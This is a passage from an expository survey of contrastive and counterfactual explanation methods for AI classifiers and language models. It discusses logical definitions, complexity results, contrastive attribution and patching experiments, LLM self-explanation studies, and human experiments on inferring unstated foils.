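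Someone with all the answers of one kind can therefore work out all the answers of the other. This gives some support to philosophers who build contrastive explanations out of ordinary ones. But "not" here means any other decision, so the definition has no place for the second prediction in the question "why this prediction and not that one?" An income of 45 would show just as well as an income of 50 that Ana's income is a "why not" explanation.

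### Alice, Bob and a set of rules

Description logics are languages for recording facts about individuals and rules about categories. Medical databases, for example, use them to classify diseases. *Can You Tell the Difference?* applies the idea of contrast to the conclusions a program draws from such rules.

In its example, job applicants get an interview if they are qualified and have published in a journal. Leading a research group or having funding makes someone qualified. Alice has a journal article, a group and funding, and she gets an interview. Bob has a publication that is not in a journal and no funding, and he does not get an interview. Two separate explanations might cite Alice's group and Bob's lack of funding, which concern different ways of being qualified. A contrastive explanation has to use the same pattern for both people. The commonality is that both have a publication.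 The difference is that only Alice's is in a journal and only she has funding.

The answer can also include conflicts. Suppose that only leading a group made people qualified, and that Bob is a postdoc, but postdocs can't lead groups under the rules. The explanation would then be that he needed to lead a group, with his being a postdoc listed as the conflict. A tool that changes features independently would return a postdoc who leads a group, without listing the conflict that makes such an applicant impossible.

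A single answer may not combine the smallest difference, the fewest conflicts and the largest commonality. In the interview example, one answer avoids conflicts and another includes more of what Alice and Bob have in common. In a simple description logic, a program can find in polynomial time an answer whose difference contains nothing that can be removed. But avoiding conflicts can require an exponentially long answer, because the program may have to introduce many new individuals.

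A prototype that minimises the difference answered about 70% of questions within ten minutes each. These answers took 3 seconds on average for simple rules and 9 seconds for more complex ones. The differences contained fewer than 1.5 statements on average, and the commonalities fewer than 0.5. However, the program chose the questions and people largely at random, whereas Ana picked Ben because she thought their cases were similar.

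*Rethinking Explanations* finds it inadequate to translate Lipton's condition directly, by listing the reasons for the fact and whatever is missing for the foil. Suppose a company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an AI expert. Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on mathematics. Bob would have got the job if mathematics were an AI topic, but pointing this out explains little to someone who doesn't know what Bob publishes on. The paper therefore separates what is already true of Bob from what is missing, and removes similar facts about Alice and Bob, such as that both are qualified.

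It also defines "corresponding", a term Lipton did not define precisely. The program takes the reasoning that led to Alice's job, replaces "Alice" with "Bob", and checks which of the resulting statements are missing. In a simple description logic, this takes polynomial time. A prototype averaged 0.4 seconds in tests on 41 sets of facts and rules.

Questions about one person and two categories, such as why Bob is a theorist rather than an AI expert, are harder. Even in the simple logic, deciding whether such a question has an explanation below a given length is NP-complete, so probably no polynomial-time method exists. Lipton's condition also worked best with two actual cases, so here questions comparing two actual cases are easier both philosophically and computationally.

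### Nine axioms

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list properties that someone might want from a program that produces counterfactuals, and prove which of them are compatible. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
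| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

The properties, or axioms, are as follows. A "case" is a combination of a temperature and an activity.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every question gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
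| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every case with this decision has |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly the values in the explanation changes the decision, whatever the new values are |
| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case does not have |
| Strong validity | Every case with the values in the explanation gets a different decision |
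| Weak validity | Putting the values in the explanation into this case changes its decision |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of properties are impossible. One is success, feasibility and sceptical validity. For example, a friend likes reading, the day is freezing, and the decision is to go to the cinema. Feasibility limits the explanation to "freezing" and "reading". "Freezing" fails because the decision would still be the cinema on a mild day. "Reading" fails because a climber would also go to the cinema when it is freezing. The two together fail because a skier would go to the cinema on a mild day. An empty explanation fails because it changes nothing. No explanation is left, so success is violated.

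This result helps explain the gap between tools and theories. Philosophers want an explanation to cite something true of the actual case, which is what feasibility requires. A tool that meets this requirement can't also guarantee both that it will always give an answer and that any change to the cited values will alter the decision. Even tool makers who know the philosophy well must therefore give up at least one of these three properties.

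But all seven combinations that the theorem rules out include success, so the conflicts arise only for a tool that must always answer. Van Fraassen accepts that some why-questions have no answer, but a company selling explanation software may be less willing to accept this.

The axioms also assume that an explanation is a single set of values. Miller's contrastive explanations are pairs, with one half for the fact and one for the foil. In "freezing rather than hot", the first value is one that the case has, and the second is one that would have changed the decision. The first half meets feasibility, and the second meets novelty and weak validity. No single non-empty set of values could meet both feasibility and novelty.

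### Five types of counterfactual

Different combinations of axioms lead to five types of explanation. Two are necessary reasons, which cite values that the case has and whose absence would change the decision:

- A global necessary reason consists of values that every case with that decision has.
- A local necessary reason consists of values that would change the decision in this case if they all changed, whatever replaced them.

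The other three are sufficient reasons, which cite values that would lead to a different decision:

- A global sufficient reason rules out the current decision in every case that has those values.
- A sceptical sufficient reason does the same, but contains only values that this case lacks.
- A credulous sufficient reason also contains only values that this case lacks, but needs to change the decision only here.

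The table gives the explanations for three cases, leaving out those that contain unnecessary values.

| Type | Hot, climbing: beach | Mild, climbing: mountain | Freezing, reading: cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Hot | None | None |
| Local necessary | Hot | Mild; climbing | None |
| Global sufficient | Mild; freezing | Hot; reading; freezing with climbing; mild with skiing | Hot; mild with climbing; freezing with skiing |
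| Sceptical sufficient | Mild; freezing | Hot; reading | Hot; mild with climbing |
| Credulous sufficient | Mild; freezing | Hot; freezing; reading; skiing | Hot; skiing; mild with climbing |

"Freezing" in the middle column shows how weak the last type is. If the day had been freezing, the climber would have gone to the cinema instead of the mountain. But skiers go to the mountain precisely when it is freezing, so "freezing" doesn't distinguish the cinema from the mountain in general.

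Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers, including those of Wachter, Mothilal and Dhurandhar, produce this weakest type, the credulous one. It is defined by two axioms, novelty and weak validity, which any tool meets if it returns new values that change the decision. The tools differ mainly in how they rank the candidates, for instance by distance or by the number of changed features. Three of the five types, local necessary, global sufficient and sceptical sufficient reasons, were new.

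So published tools vary less than they appear to. A better distance measure would select a different credulous reason, but it wouldn't produce another type of explanation.

Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons suit people better, because they are shorter and cover many possible changes. But Ana's refusal doesn't have one. Her income of 40 isn't a local necessary reason, because she would also have been refused with an income of 30. Her debt isn't one either, because she would also have been refused with a higher debt, and the two together fail for the same reason. Features with many ordered values will often cause this problem. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so if switching to it alters the decision, every possible change to that feature does.

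None of the five types includes a foil. A question in this framework consists of the possible cases, the classifier and the case to explain, and every type concerns getting any decision other than the actual one. Suppose the climber on the mild day had hoped for the beach. "If you had liked reading" is a correct credulous reason, and even a sceptical one, but that change would have sent her to the cinema. Only "if the day had been hot" explains why she was not sent to the beach.

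### What exact answers cost

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what researchers have proved about finding the best explanation. A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision. For example, the lender would have refused Ana even if she had earned 44.

A program can find the nearest counterfactual in polynomial time for four kinds of model:

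- monotonic models, where raising a given feature can only ever push the decision in one direction
- single perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold
- decision trees
- free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin

Because the lender's classifier is monotonic, finding one explanation that answers Ana's question is easy, but listing every counterfactual explanation is hard even for monotonic models.

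The problem is NP-complete for the usual kind of neural network, even when the features are all yes-or-no. It is also hard for ensembles, which combine several models, even if it is easy for each model alone. Many banks would probably want to use ensembles.

How hard it is to compute a semifactual depends on the definition. Under one definition, a semifactual is the smallest set of feature values that is enough for the decision. Artelt and colleagues list computing it as feasible for monotonic models, single perceptrons and decision trees, but it is hard for binary decision diagrams and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. Under another definition, a semifactual is the largest change that leaves the decision the same. Computing that is feasible for perceptrons and binary decision diagrams, and NP-complete for neural networks.

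One might hope to settle for an answer that is nearly the best. Artelt and colleagues prove that this can be hard as well. They consider the sum that Wachter's method tries to minimise. For neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no features, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum, unless P = NP. (Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.)

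These results concern the worst case, and decisions on ordinary loan applications may be much easier to explain. Existing programs take shortcuts that often give useful explanations. Much less is known about features that vary continuously, as income roughly does, and Artelt and colleagues found no hardness results for counterfactuals based on causal models. They suggest that researchers look for reasonably good explanations instead of the best ones and study average cases.

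An explanation also isn't good just because a program can compute it quickly. Amgoud and Cooper prove that with yes-or-no features, a program can quickly find a sceptical sufficient reason or establish that there is none. It only has to reverse every feature and check whether the decision changes. A valid explanation can therefore be "If everything about you had been different, we would have approved you."

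The amount of computation required helps explain why tools use approximate searches, which can miss the nearest input, but it doesn't explain why so many tools ignore the foil. The problem that Artelt and colleagues analyse already includes a chosen output, so letting Ana choose approval instead of review wouldn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

Her question about Ben may take even less computation to answer. With 100 features, copying Ben's values into her file one at a time would take at most 100 runs of the classifier. This method would miss differences that matter only in combination, and testing every combination would take exponential time. It also wouldn't provide the guarantees that Geibinger and colleagues require, which make their two-object problem so hard, but Lipton never asked for a guarantee that covers every possible applicant.

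### Logical differences that are not causes

A logical difference between two cases may have nothing to do with what caused the outcome. Suppose the company's rules also say that everyone with a staff badge is an employee, and Alice has a badge but Bob doesn't. The definition in *Can You Tell the Difference?* counts this difference as an explanation of why Alice is an employee and Bob is not. The difference is also as small as possible, since it contains only one statement. But Lipton would reject the explanation because the badge didn't cause Alice to be hired; she got it because she was hired. The rules let us infer the job from the badge, but they don't record which came first.

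Miller similarly criticizes Kean's early system for contrastive explanation, which uses propositional logic rather than a logic of causes. The system could find a difference between fact and foil but could not check that the difference was causal.

The risk is smaller for a classifier, because the computation runs from the features to the decision. "Ana earns 40 and Ben earns 55" reports something the two decisions depended on. But the answer about Carla in exact amounts listed her debt as a reason for her approval, even though it was the shortest answer that vocabulary allowed. Geibinger and colleagues prove that, when the formulas are in a standard form, every clause in θ follows from the description of the first object but not from the description of the second. Carla's debt meets this condition because she owes 30 and Ana doesn't.

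A proof of minimality shows that no shorter answer would meet the same logical requirements. Showing that an answer meets Lipton's condition would also require showing that what it cites for the fact is a cause of the fact, and that the foil's history contains no corresponding cause. For Alice's badge, that takes the causal knowledge that these definitions leave out.

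## Tests on models: what changes when a foil is named

The rules about Alice's badge couldn't show what caused her to be hired. With a neural network, researchers can test for causes by changing part of its input or internal state and running it again. Since 2021, several groups have used this method to test explanations that name a foil, mostly on language models.

At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. There are tens of thousands of candidates, so "why this word?" combines questions about grammar, tense and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary explanation methods usually give most weight to the last word, "from", which accounts for the "-ing"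 but would account equally well for "crying" or "walking". The word that favoured "barking" was "dog" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

### One sentence worked through

Yin and Neubig use contrastive attribution, which scores each input token by its effect on the difference between the model's scores for the fact and the foil. Unlike the Contrastive Explanation Method, which picks its own foil, this requires someone to name one. The simplest version erases a token and runs the model again. If q is a score with the full input and q′ the score after the erasure, the token's contrastive score is

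[q(fact) − q′(fact)] − [q(foil) − q′(foil)]

One of their test sentences is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The fact is "doesn't" and the foil is "don't". The verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is closer to it. Suppose the model gives the following scores.

| Word erased | Score for "doesn't" | Score for "don't" | Ordinary attribution | Contrastive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
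| None | 8 | 6 | | |
| A | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| sketch | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| of | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| lights | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

Ordinary attribution measures only the drop in the score for "doesn't", so it ranks "of" first. Removing "of" makes both continuations much less likely, because "lights" could then be the verb. But "of" supports them equally, so its contrastive score is 0, just as debt dropped out of Ana's comparison with Ben. "Sketch" ranks first in the contrastive scores, and "lights" has a negative score because it favoured the foil.

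Erasure requires a separate run of the model for every token. Faster versions use gradients, which measure how sensitive the difference is to tiny changes in each token.

Yin and Neubig tested three versions on GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, with 12 kinds of grammatical contrast. For each kind, they wrote a rule to identify the word that determines which form is grammatical, then checked how high each method ranked that word. A method scores 1 if it ranks the word first, a half if it ranks it second, and so on. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 on two kinds of sentence, one like the example and one like "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", where the subject is usually next to the verb.

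| Method | Distant subject, no foil | Distant subject, foil | Adjacent subject, no foil | Adjacent subject, foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| Erasure | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.718 | 0.836 |
| Random ranking | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

For most methods across the 12 kinds, naming a foil helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb. When the subject was next to the verb, the foil made the gradient method slightly worse, since a method that favours nearby words gets the right answer there anyway. Even with a foil, erasure barely beat a random ranking when the deciding word was far away, and it did worse than random when the subject was adjacent.

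Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had scored higher. The model's choice was wrong half the time, so the students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with the ordinary gradient method and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With the erasure method, adding the foil raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small, and the task suited contrastive explanations because the students always chose between two named words.

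### The same cause with different foils

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had earlier brought the foil into the network itself. The last layer of a neural classifier usually turns an internal state h, a long list of numbers, into one score per class by multiplying h by that class's weights. Let u be the weights for the fact minus the weights for the foil. The fact beats the foil exactly when u · h is above zero. Jacovi and colleagues therefore keep only the part of h that lies along u:

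(u · h / u · u) u

Everything discarded supports the fact and the foil equally. Lipton says a foil in conversation holds fixed whatever the two outcomes have in common, and this step does the same inside the network.

To find out whether a feature matters, they follow Woodward and intervene on it. For example, they mask some words, or remove a concept such as gender from the internal state. They then measure the change in the fact's share of the probability that the model gives to the fact and foil together:

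p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] before the intervention, minus the same fraction after it

In one test, Jacovi and colleagues used a model that decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models are known to rely on a shortcut, predicting entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. When the researchers removed the information about shared words from predictions of entailment, their measure of the effect was 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and 0.006 with "contradiction". So the shortcut helps explain why the model predicted entailment rather than neutrality, but hardly explains why it predicted entailment rather than contradiction. Lipton argued from examples that the foil affects which causes are explanatory, and this test measured that effect in a model.

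Another model predicted people's professions from short biographies. Removing gender had the largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", at 0.804. The next largest effect was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. Masking only names and pronouns lowered the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but lowered its share against "composer" by only 0.02 points. An auditor who compared paralegals with composers could easily miss the bias.

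The method removes a concept only from the model's last layer, and only to the extent that the concept appears there as a linear pattern. If removing it changes nothing, the model may still have used the concept in an earlier layer. The method also handles only alternative questions, so it couldn't compare two real people as Ana did.

### When a foil changes little

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the common claim that contrastive explanations are closer to the ones people give. They collected 100 biographies of people in five medical occupations and had three annotators mark the words in each that showed why the person was, say, a surgeon. In a second version of the task, the annotators marked the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than, for example, a physician.

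With a foil, people marked four words on average instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography they no longer marked "medical degree", which makes sense if the foil is another kind of doctor. But when Eberle and colleagues compared these words with the ones that models relied on, contrastive and ordinary model explanations agreed about equally well with both sets of human marks. The gap was at most 0.06 across all occupations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

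Part of the reason is that the models' own explanations changed little. For RoBERTa, the correlation between contrastive and ordinary scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, depending on model size. For T5, which generates its answer as text, it was only 0.38 to 0.62. In two-class tasks, the two kinds were nearly identical, because a score for one class is also a score against the other. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrast may matter more when a model has many similar classes or generates text.

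These results count against the claim that contrastive tools match human explanations better, but they are little evidence of whether the tools meet Lipton's condition. For example, the human annotators never marked gendered words, while the models gave them weight. A correct explanation of why such a model chose "nurse" rather than "surgeon" might have to include "she", which would make it match the human explanation less closely.

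Another reason for the similarity is how the scores are calculated. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate English speech. The words "I was curious" don't reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian requires a choice between "curiosa" (feminine) and "curioso" (masculine). Conti and colleagues hid parts of the recording and measured how the probabilities of the two words changed. They found that the usual method, subtracting one change from the other, fails when the fact is much more probable than the foil.

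Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.60 and "curioso" 0.02. Hiding one sound halves both probabilities, while hiding another shifts probability from one word to the other.

| Sound hidden | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Ordinary score | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.02 | | | |
| First | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

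The first sound matters for saying "curious" at all, and only the second bears on gender. The difference score still ranks the first one higher, because the foil's probability is too small to affect the result much. The relative score, which Conti and colleagues took from Jacovi's measure, ranks them correctly. (Subtracting the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities would also give the first sound 0, since that difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.)

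In translations into French, the difference score correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary, non-contrastive score, and the relative score correlated at 0.33. A method can therefore include a foil in its formula and still give nearly the same explanation as it would without one.

Conti and colleagues also checked whether the sounds they had identified controlled gender. When they hid the top 5% of features for feminine words, the model switched to the masculine form in over 70% of the cases where it still produced either form. For masculine words, the rate of switching levelled off at about 30%. They suggest that masculine may be the model's default, which it uses unless something in the voice triggers the feminine. If so, the model produces "curioso" rather than "curiosa" because a cue is absent, and hiding more of the recording can't reveal that. A follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025),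 reports that hiding between 1% and 20% of the most important features changed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples, depending on the language and model.

### Foils for real mistakes

Most of these tests use short sentences with an obvious foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to errors that language models made on standard benchmarks for mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. The fact was the first wrong token, and the foil was a token that would have led toward a correct answer.

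In one case, a user asked for a Japanese itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and a small model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instructions did not make the comma less likely, though it clearly did in a larger model from the same family. A diagnosis like this is more useful than a list of everything that made a comma likely.

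Usable pairs of fact and foil were scarce, however. Tan and colleagues found them for 17% of the failures in the agent tests, about 20% in coding and instruction-following, and 41% in mathematics. Often no single token would have corrected the answer. Even with a good pair, many mathematical errors remained unexplained. Interpreting the results also required judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on how to classify only 47% of the coding cases, but agreed on 88% after discussing their categories.

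Tan and colleagues then checked how much the choice of foil mattered. They tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same. In Jacovi's results, by contrast, changing the foil could make a cause almost irrelevant. The results may differ because several corrections of the same mistake can all depend on the same instruction, whereas "neutral" and "contradiction" are different answers.

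In a further test on 60 failures, masking the most influential tokens (1.7 on average) always removed the wrong token from first place. This is good evidence that those tokens helped cause the mistake, but weaker evidence about why the wrong token ranked above the foil, because any replacement counted as a success, even if it wasn't the foil.

*GrAInS* (2025) finds influential tokens by contrasting a preferred reply with a dispreferred one, then uses those tokens to steer the model's internal states while it runs.

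### Copying states between two runs

Attribution starts from a single input, while activation patching uses two, which Tan and colleagues call a "clean" and a "corrupted" prompt. Researchers run the model on both, copy selected internal states from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

Take the prompts "The sketch of lights" and "The sketches of lights". Suppose the score for "doesn't" minus the score for "don't" is 2 for the first prompt and −3 for the second. A researcher saves the internal state at "sketch", partway through the network, and puts it in place of the state at "sketches" in the second run. The later layers then calculate as usual. If the difference rises from −3 to 1, this one state has restored four of the five points that separate the runs:

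(patched − second run) / (first run − second run) = (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.8

If copying the state at "of" leaves the difference at −3, that state doesn't carry the information that matters. By repeating this for each word and layer, the researcher can find where the network represents singular and plural.

Patching is much closer to what Lipton asks for than a search for the nearest changed input. The question is congruent, since it asks why the model produced "doesn't" on one prompt but "don't" on the other. Both runs actually happened, and they share nearly everything, so the differences are easy to see. Patching also shows which differences are causes. Copying a state that differed without mattering, as Alice's badge did, would have no effect. An input search chooses among possible changes by distance, whereas patching identifies the states that account for the contrast with the second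 prompt.

Patching also meets Woodward's requirements fairly well, since copying a state is an intervention. But a single patch supports only one what-if claim. To support a generalisation, such as "the verb depends on the state at the main noun", the researcher has to repeat the test on many pairs of prompts. The copied state may also combine with its new surroundings in a way that no real prompt would produce, so a large effect doesn't prove that the network normally works that way.

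The researcher chooses both the foil and the comparison prompt, and a different prompt could single out a different state, just as Carla would have given Ana a different answer from Ben. Tan and colleagues point out that suitable pairs of prompts are often hard to construct for real failures. A prompt of 12,000 tokens, the average length in their agent tests, has no obvious matching prompt.

A result such as "the state at the second word in layer 12" also doesn't help a user who wants to know why a chatbot rejected her application. A program could ask her for the foil, or have a language model guess it, but it would still need to write a matched prompt and translate the state it found into words. The translation might merely name an unknown factor, a risk that Halpern and Pearl describe.

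### Asking the model itself

Most users can't patch a network, but they can ask a chatbot what would have changed its answer. Researchers can check the reply by making the suggested change to the input and giving the model the new version in a fresh conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), an early test of this kind, found that models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual. When they did produce one, their later predictions often didn't match it.

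In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could run every combination of values through each model and find the smallest change that would alter each prediction.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked. In the income task, an average of 97% of the counterfactuals worked. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and tasks, only 3% of the answers made the smallest possible change.

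When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models overcorrected. Most of the changes were now too small, so the share of income answers that worked fell to 36%. If Ana's lender used such a model, it might tell her that earning 500 would get her the loan, which is true but doesn't help her because she could qualify with much less. Or it might tell her that 42 would be enough, which is false.

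Arithmetic errors and chance explain little of the failure. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, and when Mayne and colleagues reworded the prediction task for one model in 50 ways, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording. A more likely cause is that the models didn't consider their own predictions. In the 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning that the researchers read, the model never tried to work out what it would predict, and often wrote as if the question were about some other classifier. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

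*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The share of counterfactuals that changed a model's own answer ranged from 3% to 96.5%, and each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. The edits also stayed fairly close to the original text. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Kalyvas and colleagues didn't know the smallest edit that would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word, but it takes a review well past the point where the label changes.

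Their study also shows that explanations can look more human while becoming less accurate about the model. In one condition, the model first had to list the words responsible for its answer and then edit only those. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this raised the share of edits within passages people had marked as relevant from 43% to 60% on film reviews, but the share of edits that changed the model's answer fell from 92% to 82%.

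Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025 that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The tests also have a limit that better models won't remove. They check whether a counterfactual is true of the model, and each task had only two possible answers, so any change of answer reached the foil. With three outcomes, as in Ana's case, the measure that Kalyvas and colleagues use would count a change to review as a success even if she had asked about approval.

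## Experiments with people: which foil they mean and whether contrast helps

To answer Ana's question, a program must have the right foil, which could be approval or review, but people who ask why-questions often don't state the foil. The priest didn't state his, and Willie Sutton gave a true answer to a question the priest wasn't asking. Psychologists have recently tested how listeners infer an unstated foil, and other researchers have tested whether answers that address a foil help people.

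### How people guess an unstated foil

For *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) wrote 15 short stories, three versions of each of five situations. In one story, Frank wants the room cooler, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why.

Besch and Gerstenberg split the 200 participants into four groups of about 50. One group read the why-question and chose which of three contrasts the asker had in mind. The other three groups saw no why-question and answered one of the questions in the table by choosing among three alternative events. Besch and Gerstenberg then checked whether the alternatives these groups favoured were the ones the first group took to be the foil.

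| Question put to the group | Correlation with foil choices | Variation in foil choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could happen next? (asked before the outcome) | 0.58 | 33% |

In a model with all three measures, closeness added almost no predictive power beyond people's judgments of what could have happened instead. In a separate analysis of individual choices, people's expectations before the outcome predicted foils worse than random guessing.

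Sally's story suggests why the outcome matters. Before anyone acts, Frank seems the most likely to do something, because he is the one who wants cooler air. Once we learn that Sally opened the window, we may infer that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The natural foil is then Sally turning on the air conditioning.

The result needs some caution, partly because it comes from only five situations. The question that predicted foils best is also the one most like a request for the foil, since anyone who asks why Sally opened the window is presumably thinking of something that could have happened instead. Participants also chose from ready-made lists, and they read the questions, so they couldn't hear which word the speaker stressed.

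Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, running each story 50 times. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Random guessing would match about 5. They also scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched the human spread, with lower scores being better. Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75, while one half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half. Part of this gap may arise because people disagree with one another more than a model's answers vary between runs.

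The models' answers to the different questions were also less closely related than people's were. GPT-5.2's judgments about what could have happened instead explained 37% of the variation in its foil choices, compared with 67% for the human groups. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so a current chatbot may guess foils better. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

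### What this means for tools that pick the foil

The Contrastive Explanation Method uses the class that is easiest to reach as the foil, and foil trees default to the model's second choice. These rules resemble choosing the closest alternative, which predicted the foils people meant less well than asking people what could have happened instead. Ana missed review by 5 points and approval by 10, so review is the closest alternative to her refusal. But if most people would say that the lender could have approved her, approval is probably a better guess at the foil.

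The experiment didn't test the tools' rules directly, though. Participants judged how close one everyday event was to another, while the tools compare lists of numbers or class scores. A correlation of 0.62 is also high enough to be useful. A tool that has no information about the asker may do reasonably well using the nearest alternative as the foil, as long as it shows her that foil so she can correct it.

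Another option is to answer for every plausible foil. When a question names no foil, Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works out the answer for each possible foil and combines the answers. Ana would similarly get both thresholds, 25 for review and 30 for approval. That works with two foils, but the answer grows as foils are added, and short answers are one of the main attractions of contrast.

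### Shorter answers from software agents

A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on goals, beliefs and preferences that its programmers have written down. As with Kean's early system, an explanation program can look up the reasons for an action.

In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

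- it wants kitchen coffee
- it has its own card
- a staff card is available
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is out
- it would rather use its own card than a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, only two parts of the explanation remain: it has a card, and it prefers to use its own. The other four drop out because they would be just as true if it had borrowed a card. Lipton calls this effect fixing.

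Winikoff generated 1,000 random structures of goals and actions and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations for each action. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. Contrast therefore shortens explanations more when the agent is more complex.

Winikoff then ran an experiment and analysed responses from 104 participants. They read six scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

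People favoured the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, they preferred "because I do not have a mixer" to a version that added that it wanted to make pancakes. But when it flipped a pancake with a spatula, they preferred the full version. The program had used tossing the pancake as the foil, so the contrastive answer was only that the robot had a spatula. The program had filtered out the fact that the first side was done, which anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know.

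A drone scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it hadn't yet reached the station, so it couldn't start charging. This correctly explains why it was flying rather than charging, but most people would probably wonder why it wasn't guiding the rescuer. Only the full explanation mentioned the low battery.

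The results for trust were more favourable to contrast. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. In one of the six scenarios, people also felt that they understood the system better with contrastive explanations, but one such result in six tests could easily be due to chance. People rated the two kinds of explanation about equally for quality and level of detail.

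In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Yet these were the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. They may also give readers more to question, which would be useful if the system had made a mistake.

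The experiment can't settle that, because the robot and the drone always behaved sensibly. Higher trust was therefore appropriate, but contrastive explanations might raise trust in a faulty system just as much. The experiment also didn't test whether people could predict what the robot or drone would do next, so "understanding" means only that people felt they understood.

### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

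In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a more objective outcome, whether people made better decisions after the explanations stopped. Participants had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates for her.

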